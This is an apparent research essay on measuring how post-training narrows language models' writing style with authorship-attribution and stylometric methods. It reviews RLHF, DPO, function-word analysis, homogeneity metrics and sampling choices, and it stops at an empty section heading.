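# Measuring how post-training narrows the writing style of language models with authorship attribution methods

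## Post-training, writing style and authorship methods

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in the style that text suggests. Post-training covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. Many readers find the prose of such assistants uniform. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that post-trained models produce less varied outputs than their base counterparts, though this variety includes differences in meaning as well as style.

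Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Scholars developed many of its methods to determine who wrote disputed texts. The same methods may show how much of a base model's stylistic range remains after post-training.

### What each stage trains on

When asked to "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old", GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might well respond with a list of similar requests, as Fortune (2022) reported. Such a list is a plausible continuation of the prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traces the problem to GPT-3's training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do the user's task.

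Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models continued the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences, then stops. The pair illustrates a change of style, but showing a loss of variety would require many outputs from each model.

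In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a three-step procedure that many later recipes adapt. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a labeler might write a good explanation of the moon landing for a small child, and training would raise the probability of that explanation token by token. In the second step, the model produces between four and nine explanations, the labeler ranks them, and the rankings are used to train a reward model, which scores responses. In the third step, the model writes a new explanation, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. The second and third steps together are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI estimated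 that the whole procedure used under 2 per cent of the compute and data used for pretraining.

Labelers' prose therefore enters InstructGPT's post-training only through the demonstrations. After that, they only choose among texts that a model wrote. Lambert describes this kind of preference tuning as "largely about style of language and subtle human preferences". He also discusses a stronger view from the paper *LIMA*, that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. Lambert rejects that as an account of current post-training, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. For style alone, the view remains a reasonable starting point. If tuning picks out one way of writing from the many that a base model can produce, the model's range of styles should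 narrow somewhat.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. No such check exists for whether an explanation of the moon landing is good. A program could confirm that the explanation has the two paragraphs a user asked for, but it would not assess the wording.

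Recent post-training recipes keep the stages in the same order but change what goes into them. The table compares InstructGPT with the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the weights and training data.

| Stage | InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, from Karouzos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts, with answers by labelers | About 2.2 million examples, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources |
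| Preference data | About 33,000 prompts, with labelers' rankings of model outputs | About 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, with scores from the reward model | About 105,000 prompts, with scores from automatic checks |

Much less of the newer post-training data comes from people hired to write or rank answers. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes preference pairs that need no judge. A model with 3 billion parameters writes the preferred response and a model with 1.5 billion writes the rejected one, because the larger model's response is assumed to be better. Olmo 3's developers adopted pairs like these. If a model trained this way has a uniform style, that style could come from the models that wrote its training data, which an explanation based on human raters' taste would miss.

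### Reward models, and why DPO has no separate one

A reward model is a language model adapted to return a single number. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model with 6 billion parameters, removed its final layer, and trained it to read a prompt with a response and output a score. The score has meaning only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. For two responses A and B, training fits the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ so that

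$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that a labeler prefers A. The labelers themselves agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted about 70 per cent of the choices. A single score thus stands in for a fair amount of disagreement about what reads well.

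Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score also penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. This penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), it also helps preserve variety and stop the model from settling on single high-reward answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on preference pairs directly. It rests on an exact relation between a reward function and the model that best satisfies it under the penalty. Solved for the reward, the relation reads

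$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model assigns to response y given prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the model before tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term, c(x), depends only on the prompt. It cancels because the preference formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The formula can then be written in terms of the two models' probabilities, and training can adjust the tuned model to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

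DPO therefore produces no separate network that scores text. The reward is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the tuned and original models give a text. If tuning makes one explanation of the moon landing ten times as probable and leaves the probability of another unchanged, the first explanation's implicit reward is higher by β log 10. Anyone with both models can compute this difference. If someone says that "the reward model" made a DPO-tuned model's prose uniform, they can only mean this implicit reward or the preference data behind it.

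### Why small habits identify a writer

The best-known demonstration that common words can identify a writer concerns *The Federalist*, a series of essays that urged New York to ratify the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 of them anonymously in newspapers in 1787 and 1788, and later lists of authors conflicted over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) used the dispute to test statistical methods. The case was hard because both men wrote in the same ornate style, and even their average sentence lengths in the undisputed essays were nearly equal, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

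Some small words did separate Hamilton from Madison. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, and Madison about once in 6,000. Words like "war" were of no use because their rates follow the subject under discussion. Mosteller and Wallace counted words in 48 Hamilton texts, and "war" does not occur in 23 of them but occurs at least 14 times per 1,000 words in another. They called such words contextual and considered them dangerous. They preferred function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, whose rates stay fairly steady when the topic changes.

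Mosteller and Wallace combined a pool of 165 words, most of them weak evidence on their own. In the simpler of their two analyses, they used about half of the texts of known authorship to choose and weight words, then tested the weighted sum on the other half. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers. A later critique, *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, finds problems in the choice of comparison texts. The Madison texts included a single essay of 40,000 words, which Mosteller and Wallace cut into 20 pieces.

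Function words are usually thought to identify authors well because writers use them constantly and give them little attention. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, cites the rule that good evidence of authorship is "frequent and easily quantifiable and relatively immune from conscious control". Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, tested whether such habits persist when the topic changes. They compared counts of three-character sequences in reports by named analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. A report resembled its author's reports on other topics (mean similarity 0.83) more closely than it resembled colleagues' reports on the same topic (0.72).

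Function words have practical advantages for studying language models too. They are frequent in any model's output, topic affects them little, and a labeler comparing responses is unlikely to pay attention to them. The argument that writers have little conscious control over these words does not apply neatly to a model, because training can change the probability of "of" as readily as that of any noun.

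### Attribution, verification and a change of use

Mosteller and Wallace worked on authorship attribution, the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Janicijevic (2026), in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, cites a survey that treats attribution as broadly solved when the list of candidates is fixed and each has left plenty of text. Attribution is harder when texts are very short, when the genre changes, or when the true author may be missing from the list. Authorship verification, which needs no list of candidates, is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. For language models, attribution means identifying which model wrote a passage, and verification means deciding whether the same model wrote two passages.

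Detecting AI text is also a separate task. A detector classifies text as written by a person or a machine, and it groups all machine text together. It could succeed against a model with fifty distinct styles, as long as none of them resembled human prose, so its accuracy is poor evidence of how varied a model's writing is.

Scholars built attribution and verification methods to tell authors apart. Research on post-training uses them to measure how much a set of texts differs. Mosteller and Wallace also had to estimate variation within one author's writing, because it interferes with attribution. When they cut Hamilton's essays into blocks of about 200 words and counted individual words, chance alone explained the variation in "any" from block to block, but not the variation in "his". For words like "his", they also tried a distribution that fits a writer whose underlying rate of use changes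 from one piece to the next.

Attribution accuracy is harder to interpret when it is used to measure narrowing, because attribution gets easier both when authors' styles become more different and when each author becomes more consistent. High accuracy at identifying the source model is therefore compatible with every model having become more uniform. Low accuracy is also ambiguous. Iakovlev and Littvay could not identify individual speechwriters within scripted political speeches, and they suggest that editing had removed the differences. That may be right, but one of their datasets had only 23 speeches, and a method can also fail when there is too little text.

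### What counts as an author

Even human texts are not always written by the person named as the author. Staff draft many of the tweets, speeches and reports that go out under a politician's name. In the Congressional Research Service reports, by contrast, several analysts' work fell into more than one cluster, probably because short and long reports follow different templates. Iakovlev and Littvay warn that one writer may correspond to several clusters when format or period varies.

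Researchers who apply authorship attribution to language models have to decide what counts as an author. One option is to treat each model as a single author, but developers may release several versions of one model. Olmo 3, for example, comes with a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and a study can treat those checkpoints as one author or as several.

The author can also be a persona that the model adopts when prompted. Lambert gives two replies to a user panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one warm. If each voice counts as an author, the test is whether the voices stay distinct after tuning.

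Each sample can also be treated as a separate author. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs for every prompt, and a researcher could test whether a verification method attributes all 16 to the same author. Even if it does, the model's blunt and warm voices might still be easy to tell apart, so findings about one kind of author may not hold for another.

The research addresses whether tools designed to tell authors apart can measure a narrowing of style within a model's output, and whether any narrowing they find is evidence about the reward model. InstructGPT was trained to imitate labelers' demonstrations before any reward model scored its text, and Olmo 3 Instruct went through DPO and automatic checks without a separate reward model at any stage. A narrower style after post-training is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

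## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

A claim that post-training narrowed a model's style can refer to at least four quantities, each an average distance between texts. Within-model spread is the distance between texts by the same model, usually several answers to one prompt. Between-model distance is the distance between texts by different models. Distance from human writing is the distance between a model's texts and texts people wrote for the same purpose. Range across requested voices is the distance between texts one model writes when asked for different voices, such as the blunt and warm replies in Lambert's example.

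### Four distances in one small example

Suppose two models, A and B, each explain the moon landing twice before tuning and twice after, and a researcher measures style only by counting function words per 100 words. Before tuning, A's explanations contain 40 and 50, and B's contain 50 and 60. After tuning, A's contain 42 and 44, and B's contain 56 and 58. A teacher's explanation contains 43. The researcher also asks A for a blunt version and a warm version, which contain 45 and 46 before tuning, and 38 and 48 after.

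| Average difference in function words per 100 words | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Within-model spread, A and B alike | 10 | 2 |
| Between-model distance | 10 | 14 |
| Distance from human writing, model A | 5 | 1 |
| Distance from human writing, model B | 12 | 14 |
| Range across requested voices, model A | 1 | 10 |

Each model has become more predictable, but the two have become easier to tell apart. A has moved towards the teacher's explanation, and B has moved away from it. A can also write in a wider range of voices when asked, a plausible effect of training a model to follow instructions. Of the changes in the table, "stylistic collapse" describes only the one in within-model spread.

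The four quantities can move in different directions, but they are not independent. Let model A's texts have mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$ on some feature, and model B's have $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$. For a text $a$ from A and a text $b$ from B, drawn independently, the expected squared difference is

$$E[(a-b)^2] = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

On the same scale, two texts from A differ by $2\sigma_A^2$. The between-model distance therefore includes the variation within each model as well as the gap between their average styles. If both models narrow while their average styles stay the same, the between-model distance falls even though the gap between those averages has not changed.

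Distance from human writing has the same weakness. Suppose a model starts with the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$ as human writers. The squared difference between a model text and a human text then averages $2\sigma^2$, the same as between two human texts. If the model loses all its variety and always produces the human average, this drops to $\sigma^2$, so by this measure the model is closer to a typical human writer than another human writer is.

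A researcher can guard against this by also reporting the spread among the human texts, or by choosing a statistic that compares whole distributions. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) takes the second approach, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy. A model that always wrote the average human text would score badly on this statistic because its texts would not vary as human texts do.

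### A common scale for different metrics

Stylistic metrics come in different units, so researchers cannot directly compare a difference in punctuation with a difference in vocabulary. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a normalized score to make such differences comparable. They applied 25 metrics of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and presentation to 18 post-trained models.

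Their prompts came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real chatbot queries that allow many good answers. They took 300 of these and removed instructions about style or format, such as "in Hemingway's style", because the instructions themselves would have made the responses alike. A separate model then discarded responses that were off topic, unfinished or contained leaked text. This left 279 prompts with at least 30 valid responses from every model.

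The metric closest to traditional stylometry is a function-word profile, which records how a response's function words divide among seven classes: articles, prepositions, coordinating conjunctions, subordinating conjunctions, pronouns, auxiliary verbs and particles. The distance between two profiles is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. This profile is much coarser than the word lists of Mosteller and Wallace, because it would count Hamilton's "upon" the same as any other preposition.

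For each prompt, Qiu and colleagues averaged the distances between responses by the same model ($D_{\text{intra}}$) and between responses by different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), then averaged over prompts. For a reference level ($D_{\text{random}}$), they drew 10,000 pairs of responses from all prompts and models together. The normalized similarity is

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

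N is 1 when responses by different models are as close as responses by the same model. It is 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. For the function-word profile, the average distance was 0.018 within models, 0.036 between models and 0.079 for random pairs, so

$$N = \frac{0.079 - 0.036}{0.079 - 0.018} = \frac{0.043}{0.061} \approx 0.70$$

Suppose each model becomes more consistent and the within-model figure halves to 0.009, while the other two figures stay the same. The denominator grows to 0.070 and N falls to about 0.61. The distance between the models is still 0.036, but someone who saw only N might conclude that they had moved apart.

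N can also stay the same when each model's writing becomes less varied. The equation for squared differences suggests that narrowing within models would usually lower the other two distances as well. If all three fell by 0.009, to 0.009, 0.027 and 0.070, N would still be about 0.70, even though every model had lost half its internal variety. Studies that report N should therefore report the raw distances too. Qiu and colleagues report both, and use only the raw distances to examine changes over time.

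N is also harder to interpret for habits that depend on the model but hardly on the prompt. With 18 models, about 17 in 18 random pairs come from two different models. For such a habit, the random distance is therefore almost the same as the between-model distance, and N is close to zero even if the models barely differ. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for metrics of this kind, and treat N as a relative ranking.

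The prompt clearly affects the function-word profile, whose random distance is more than twice its between-model distance. Scholars value function words because they depend little on topic, but these prompts also vary in genre. They ask for jokes, poems, emails and explanations, which probably differ in their balance of pronouns and articles.

### What the 18 models share

The table gives the raw distances and N for six of the 25 metrics. Embedding distance is based on vectors that a network computes for whole responses, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. ROUGE-L measures shared wording by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts have in the same order. For headings and stock openings, the distance is the share of pairs in which only one response has the feature.

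| Metric, from Qiu and colleagues | Within models | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Function-word profile | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.704 |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening, such as "Certainly!" | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

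Qiu and colleagues summarize the pattern as "models say similar things in different words". Meaning, measured by the embedding, has the highest N of all 25 metrics, and stock openings and closings have the lowest. About 7 per cent of pairs of responses by the same model differ in whether they begin with a stock phrase, compared with about 32 per cent of pairs by different models.

Function words may still be useful for telling models apart, even though their N is fairly high. Measured by N, the models look more alike in their function-word profiles than in their exact wording. But attribution needs the distance between models to be large relative to the variation within each model. The between-model distance is twice the within-model distance for function words, and only 12 per cent greater for ROUGE-L.

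### What readers notice

The complaint that assistants all write alike comes from readers, so we should know which metrics match readers' impressions. Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators judge 90 pairs of responses, with three annotators for each pair. The annotators first rated overall similarity on a five-point scale. A day later they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in meaning and in form, which included layout, sentence construction and register.

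Meaning influenced the overall similarity ratings more than form did, but form had some influence of its own. The correlation with overall similarity was 0.71 for meaning with form held constant, and 0.33 for form with meaning held constant. Annotators agreed more about form than about meaning, so people seem able to judge form fairly reliably.

Embedding similarity correlated moderately with the meaning ratings (0.42) but not significantly with the form ratings (0.14). In one pair, both responses explain what a linear graph is. One has headings, formal notation, lists of properties and a conclusion, while the other is a few short paragraphs with a list. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but all three annotators gave the pair the lowest possible rating for form.

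Whether a response used lists was the best predictor of the form ratings, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers had edited some responses to vary headings, bullet points and stock phrases, so the correlations for those features may differ in unedited text. StyleDistance, a style embedding, correlated with form at 0.51 but also with meaning at 0.42, so it does not isolate style completely. The function-word profile correlated with form at only 0.25.

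Function words can still be good evidence of authorship, but a drop in how much their use varies may not be the uniformity that readers complain about. To explain that complaint, a study should also measure lists, headings and length.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

Fifteen of the 18 models come from five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), each with one release per year from 2024 to 2026. Within-model distances changed significantly on 22 of the 25 metrics and fell on 17 of those. Between-model distances changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14. Over these two years, the models mostly became more consistent individually and more distinct from one another.

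For function words per 100 words, for example, the average difference between two responses by the same model fell from 2.9 to 2.5, while the average difference between responses by different models rose from 4.0 to 5.2. The models' average rates must have moved apart, because narrowing around unchanged averages would have lowered the second figure.

Some features changed in the opposite direction. The models converged in their use of lists, where the distance between them fell by 40 per cent, while the distance for stock closings rose by 169 per cent.

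The counts of 17 and 14 metrics are weaker evidence than they may appear, because many of the 25 metrics overlap, such as list use and list density. Five families give only ten pairs of models in each year, and most of the models are small. Qiu and colleagues could not hold size or architecture constant across releases, and they describe the trends without attributing them to a cause. Their comparison of checkpoints from the same training pipeline is better suited to isolating the effect of post-training.

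*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that seems to conflict with this one. The researchers tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and completed the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of common objects. They grouped the releases into nine periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers.

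On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each family in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

Both studies found that the embedding distance between models fell. In Qiu and colleagues' study, it fell by 10 per cent from 2024 to 2026. But when they used the same embedding network to match responses sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by almost 10 per cent. Responses can become more similar in general content while their details and wording diverge.

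Patel and colleagues collected one response per model and prompt, so their data cannot be used to estimate how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. They used cosine distance, which equals half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length one. The earlier equation therefore applies, and the average distance between two models includes each model's own variation. The fall in distance could mean that the models' typical answers moved closer together, that each model's responses became less varied, or both. Collecting several responses from each model to each prompt would distinguish these explanations.

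### How similar is too similar?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat and made the best-known case that models have become homogeneous. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts. For each model and prompt, they averaged the embedding similarity among the 50 responses, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

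Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired responses from the whole collection have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline", but it is the only reference they give.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a baseline of random pairs of texts is far too easy to beat. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. These texts have no topic, vocabulary or format in common. Two people answering the same question would also write texts much more similar than these.

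Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a harder comparison in responses shared by Jiang and colleagues from 43 of the original project's models. They selected pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. To identify different ideas, they grouped the response embeddings into clusters for 50 prompts. For 15 prompts, they also had a language model label the main idea of each response without using embeddings.

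| Embedding similarity, from Schaeffer and colleagues | Median | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 20% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas therefore pass the threshold of 0.8. Much of the similarity that looked like convergence comes from answering the same question, but some remains under the harder test. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. This is 1.9 times the rate for pairs with different ideas under the clustering method and 3.1 times the rate under the labelling method. These ratios are approximate because the two groups analysed different sets of models.

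Comparing model responses only with each other cannot show whether people would have been more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the result could be a loss of variety or a fair reflection of human habit. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdsourced human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Patel and colleagues cite studies of standard creativity tests that do include human participants and find model outputs substantially less diverse. Those tests measure ideas, so they do not show how much people's prose style varies on the same task.

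### What the dispute means for style

The objection to unrelated prompts applies to style as well as meaning. A poem and a business email use different function words regardless of who writes them. If two emails are closer in style than random pairs of texts, this may therefore only reflect the conventions of email. The random distance in N has the same problem, though N also compares between-model distance with within-model distance on the same prompts, and the shared prompt affects both of those distances.

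Thresholds are equally hard to transfer. If an authorship-verification model gives two assistant responses a high score for common authorship, a researcher needs to know how often it gives such scores to texts by different people on the same task. The figures of 20 and 32 per cent do not give this rate, because they describe how one embedding model responds to differences in ideas. A function-word measure would have its own distribution.

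The comparison with different ideas has no exact equivalent in the study of style. The closest would be a set of texts written for the same task and known to be by different authors. The distances between these texts would show how much style differs between authors when topic, length and genre are roughly the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that their harder comparison uses model responses, which may share a house style. That style could distort a study of ideas by making different ideas look similar, but it is what a researcher studying style wants to detect. To check its influence, they compared responses to different prompts and found a median similarity of 0.111 for pairs by the same model and 0.109 for pairs by different models. Without a shared topic, a model's style has almost no effect on this embedding, so the embedding is poorly suited to measuring stylistic collapse.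 The original finding and the critique are both mainly about content.

Within-model spread depends on the prompt as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised a measure of how many independent directions a model's responses occupy in the embedding space from 17.4 to 28.9. Low spread under a plain request therefore does not show how widely a model could write if asked, so range across requested voices needs to be measured separately.

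### A recommended set of comparisons

The most useful addition to a study of stylistic narrowing would be human texts written for the same prompts. Researchers can ask people to write them, with some check that the participants did the writing, or start from human texts and construct prompts to match. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* does the second. For spoken English, it gives a model details about the speakers and setting of conversations in the British National Corpus 2014 and prompts it to write a conversation to fit. This keeps the register the same and avoids relying on crowdworkers for the human texts.

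Human answers to a prompt normally come from different people, so their spread measures variation between authors. This makes it a natural benchmark for the distance between models. It is also a fair benchmark for the spread within one model if the concern is that one model now writes what many people used to write. Testing whether a model is more repetitive than an individual would instead require several texts by each person, preferably written on different occasions, because someone who answers the same question twice in a row will remember the first answer.

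The study should also include several responses from each of the other models to the same prompts. Without these responses, a researcher cannot tell whether a tuned model has moved towards a style that all assistants share or towards one of its own. The report should give within-model and between-model distances separately and in their original units, with N as a supplement.

Finally, uncertainty should be estimated by resampling prompts. Thirty responses to a prompt form 435 pairs, so 279 prompts give more than 120,000 pairs for each model. These pairs are far from independent, because each response appears in 29 of them and all the responses to a prompt share its topic and genre. A confidence interval that treated them as independent would be much too narrow.

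Qiu and colleagues instead draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the distances. They do this 10,000 times and take the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Each draw uses the same prompts for every model and year, so an unusual selection affects both sides of a comparison.

Such an interval accounts for the choice of prompts but treats the models as fixed. Patel and colleagues resampled the models and kept the prompts fixed, even though their Alternate Uses Task had only ten objects. A claim about how post-training affects language models in general requires resampling both prompts and models, with enough independently trained models to make resampling them informative.

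## Collecting comparable text from base and tuned models

Base models continue text and tuned models answer requests, so a researcher who wanted an account of the moon landing from each would normally give the base model an opening sentence and the tuned model an instruction. The two accounts would then differ because of the inputs as well as the training.

Chat software also places each message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of hidden markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Post-training examples usually contain these markers, but ordinary web text does not.

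### Ways to get the same task from both models

Researchers can give both models the opening of a human text and collect their continuations. This fixes the topic, genre and register, and the rest of the human text serves as a comparison. Reinhart and colleagues built a corpus of such continuations for *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025). For *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) gave models only a New York Times headline and the first few words of the article's lead paragraph. In trial runs with too few of those words, some models struggled to produce coherent text. All the articles appeared after the models' release, so the models could not have memorized them.

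A longer opening gives more control over the topic, but it also supplies a style to imitate. A model might match a different author in each passage and so appear varied, even if it writes in only one style when it has no opening to imitate. The inputs may also differ even when the models share the same opening. In *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the base model receives only the opening of a story, while the tuned models also receive a chat template and an instruction.

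Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the real request, so that a base model can answer by continuing the pattern. Qiu and colleagues gave three examples to the base models behind OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tried the same examples with and without Markdown, the symbols that mark headings, bold text and lists. When the examples had Markdown, their quality filter discarded about 9 per cent of each base model's responses. The share rose to 24 per cent for OLMo 3's base model and 18 per cent for the Llama model behind Tülu 3 when the Markdown was removed.

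The base model may also copy the length and tone of the examples. If every prompt includes the same three examples, its responses could look uniform because they all imitate the same texts. Using different human-written examples for different prompts reduces this risk, and the tuned model should receive the same examples as the base model for each prompt. Qiu and colleagues use their base models only as a reference point and draw their conclusions about training from the tuned checkpoints.

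A researcher can also give both models the same plain instruction, but the base model may respond with more instructions, as GPT-3 did. Rewriting the request as a title, such as "The moon landing, explained for six-year-olds", makes the base model more likely to continue with an article.

The researcher can run the tuned model without its chat template on any of these inputs. Both models then receive the same text, but the tuned model lacks the format it was trained to answer in.

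### What the chat template does to diversity

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how much the template matters by giving five tuned models the same tasks, once in the full chat template and once as a bare instruction. For six tasks, such as answering everyday questions and finishing stories, they collected ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. For the other three, which asked for news, travel and book suggestions, they collected 1,024 responses and measured the variety of topics, places or titles.

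The bare instruction produced more diverse responses in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B completed stories from the ROCStories collection, the average distance doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. These measures mostly concern meaning. The closest evidence on style comes from the news task, where response length, number of sentences and share of content words all varied more without the template.

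The effect does not depend on the exact markers. Yun and colleagues also tried meaningless markers, and only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and both formats gave less diversity than the bare instruction.

However, removing the template also makes a tuned model less capable. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on examples in a chat template, then tested it with and without one. Without the template, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 39 to 24 per cent, and its score on following precise instructions fell from 31 to 16 per cent. The base model scored 26 and 18 per cent. Removing the template seems to have bypassed much of the tuning, so some of the added diversity may come from worse answers.

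They also fine-tuned a version on plain instructions, which therefore had no template to lose. The table gives its diversity on two story tasks.

| Format used with Llama 3.2 3B | WritingPrompts | ROCStories |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template in training and testing | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Chat template in training, bare instruction in testing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Plain instructions in training and testing | 0.53 | 0.40 |

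Yun and colleagues describe the two versions tested without a template as on par, which is about right for WritingPrompts. On ROCStories, the version trained on plain instructions recovers only about a third of the difference, so much of the gain there probably comes from the mismatch between training and testing.

For a study of post-training, these results suggest splitting the gap between the models into two parts. If S is within-model spread, then

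$$S_{\text{base, plain}} - S_{\text{tuned, chat}} = (S_{\text{base, plain}} - S_{\text{tuned, plain}}) + (S_{\text{tuned, plain}} - S_{\text{tuned, chat}})$$

The first bracket compares two models on the same input, and the second compares the same model on two inputs. Yun and colleagues measured diversity only in tuned models, so their results are relevant only to the second bracket.

The template markers influence the tuned model because post-training taught it how to respond to them, so their effect is also a product of training and should not simply be subtracted from the gap as an error. But reporting the total gap as if both models had received the same input would be misleading.

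### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At temperature T, software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely.

Using the same temperature for both models does not guarantee a neutral comparison. Suppose the probability of choosing "but" over "however" at some point in a text is 0.6 for a base model and 0.95 for a tuned model. At temperature 1, two responses from the base model differ in this choice 48 per cent of the time, and two from the tuned model 9.5 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 5. At temperature 0.6, the figures are 45 and 1.5 per cent, a ratio of about 31.

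Top-p sampling has a similar effect. It keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the tuned model in this example always writes "but", while the base model still uses both words.

Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for all their Olmo 3 models, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Matched settings better isolate the effect of training, but recommended settings are closer to what users see, so a study can report both. For the matched comparison, I would favour temperature 1 with no top-p limit, because this samples from the probabilities that training produced.

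Researchers should also turn off the repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words already used and so changes how often function words appear.

The number of samples per prompt ranges from 10 in Yun and colleagues' main tasks to at least 30 in Qiu and colleagues' study. Beyond 10 or 20 samples, additional compute is usually better used on new prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

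A study should use the same number of prompts for each of several genres and report results for each genre. A study of news alone avoids confusing genre with authorship, but its findings may not apply to stories or letters.

### Length and formatting

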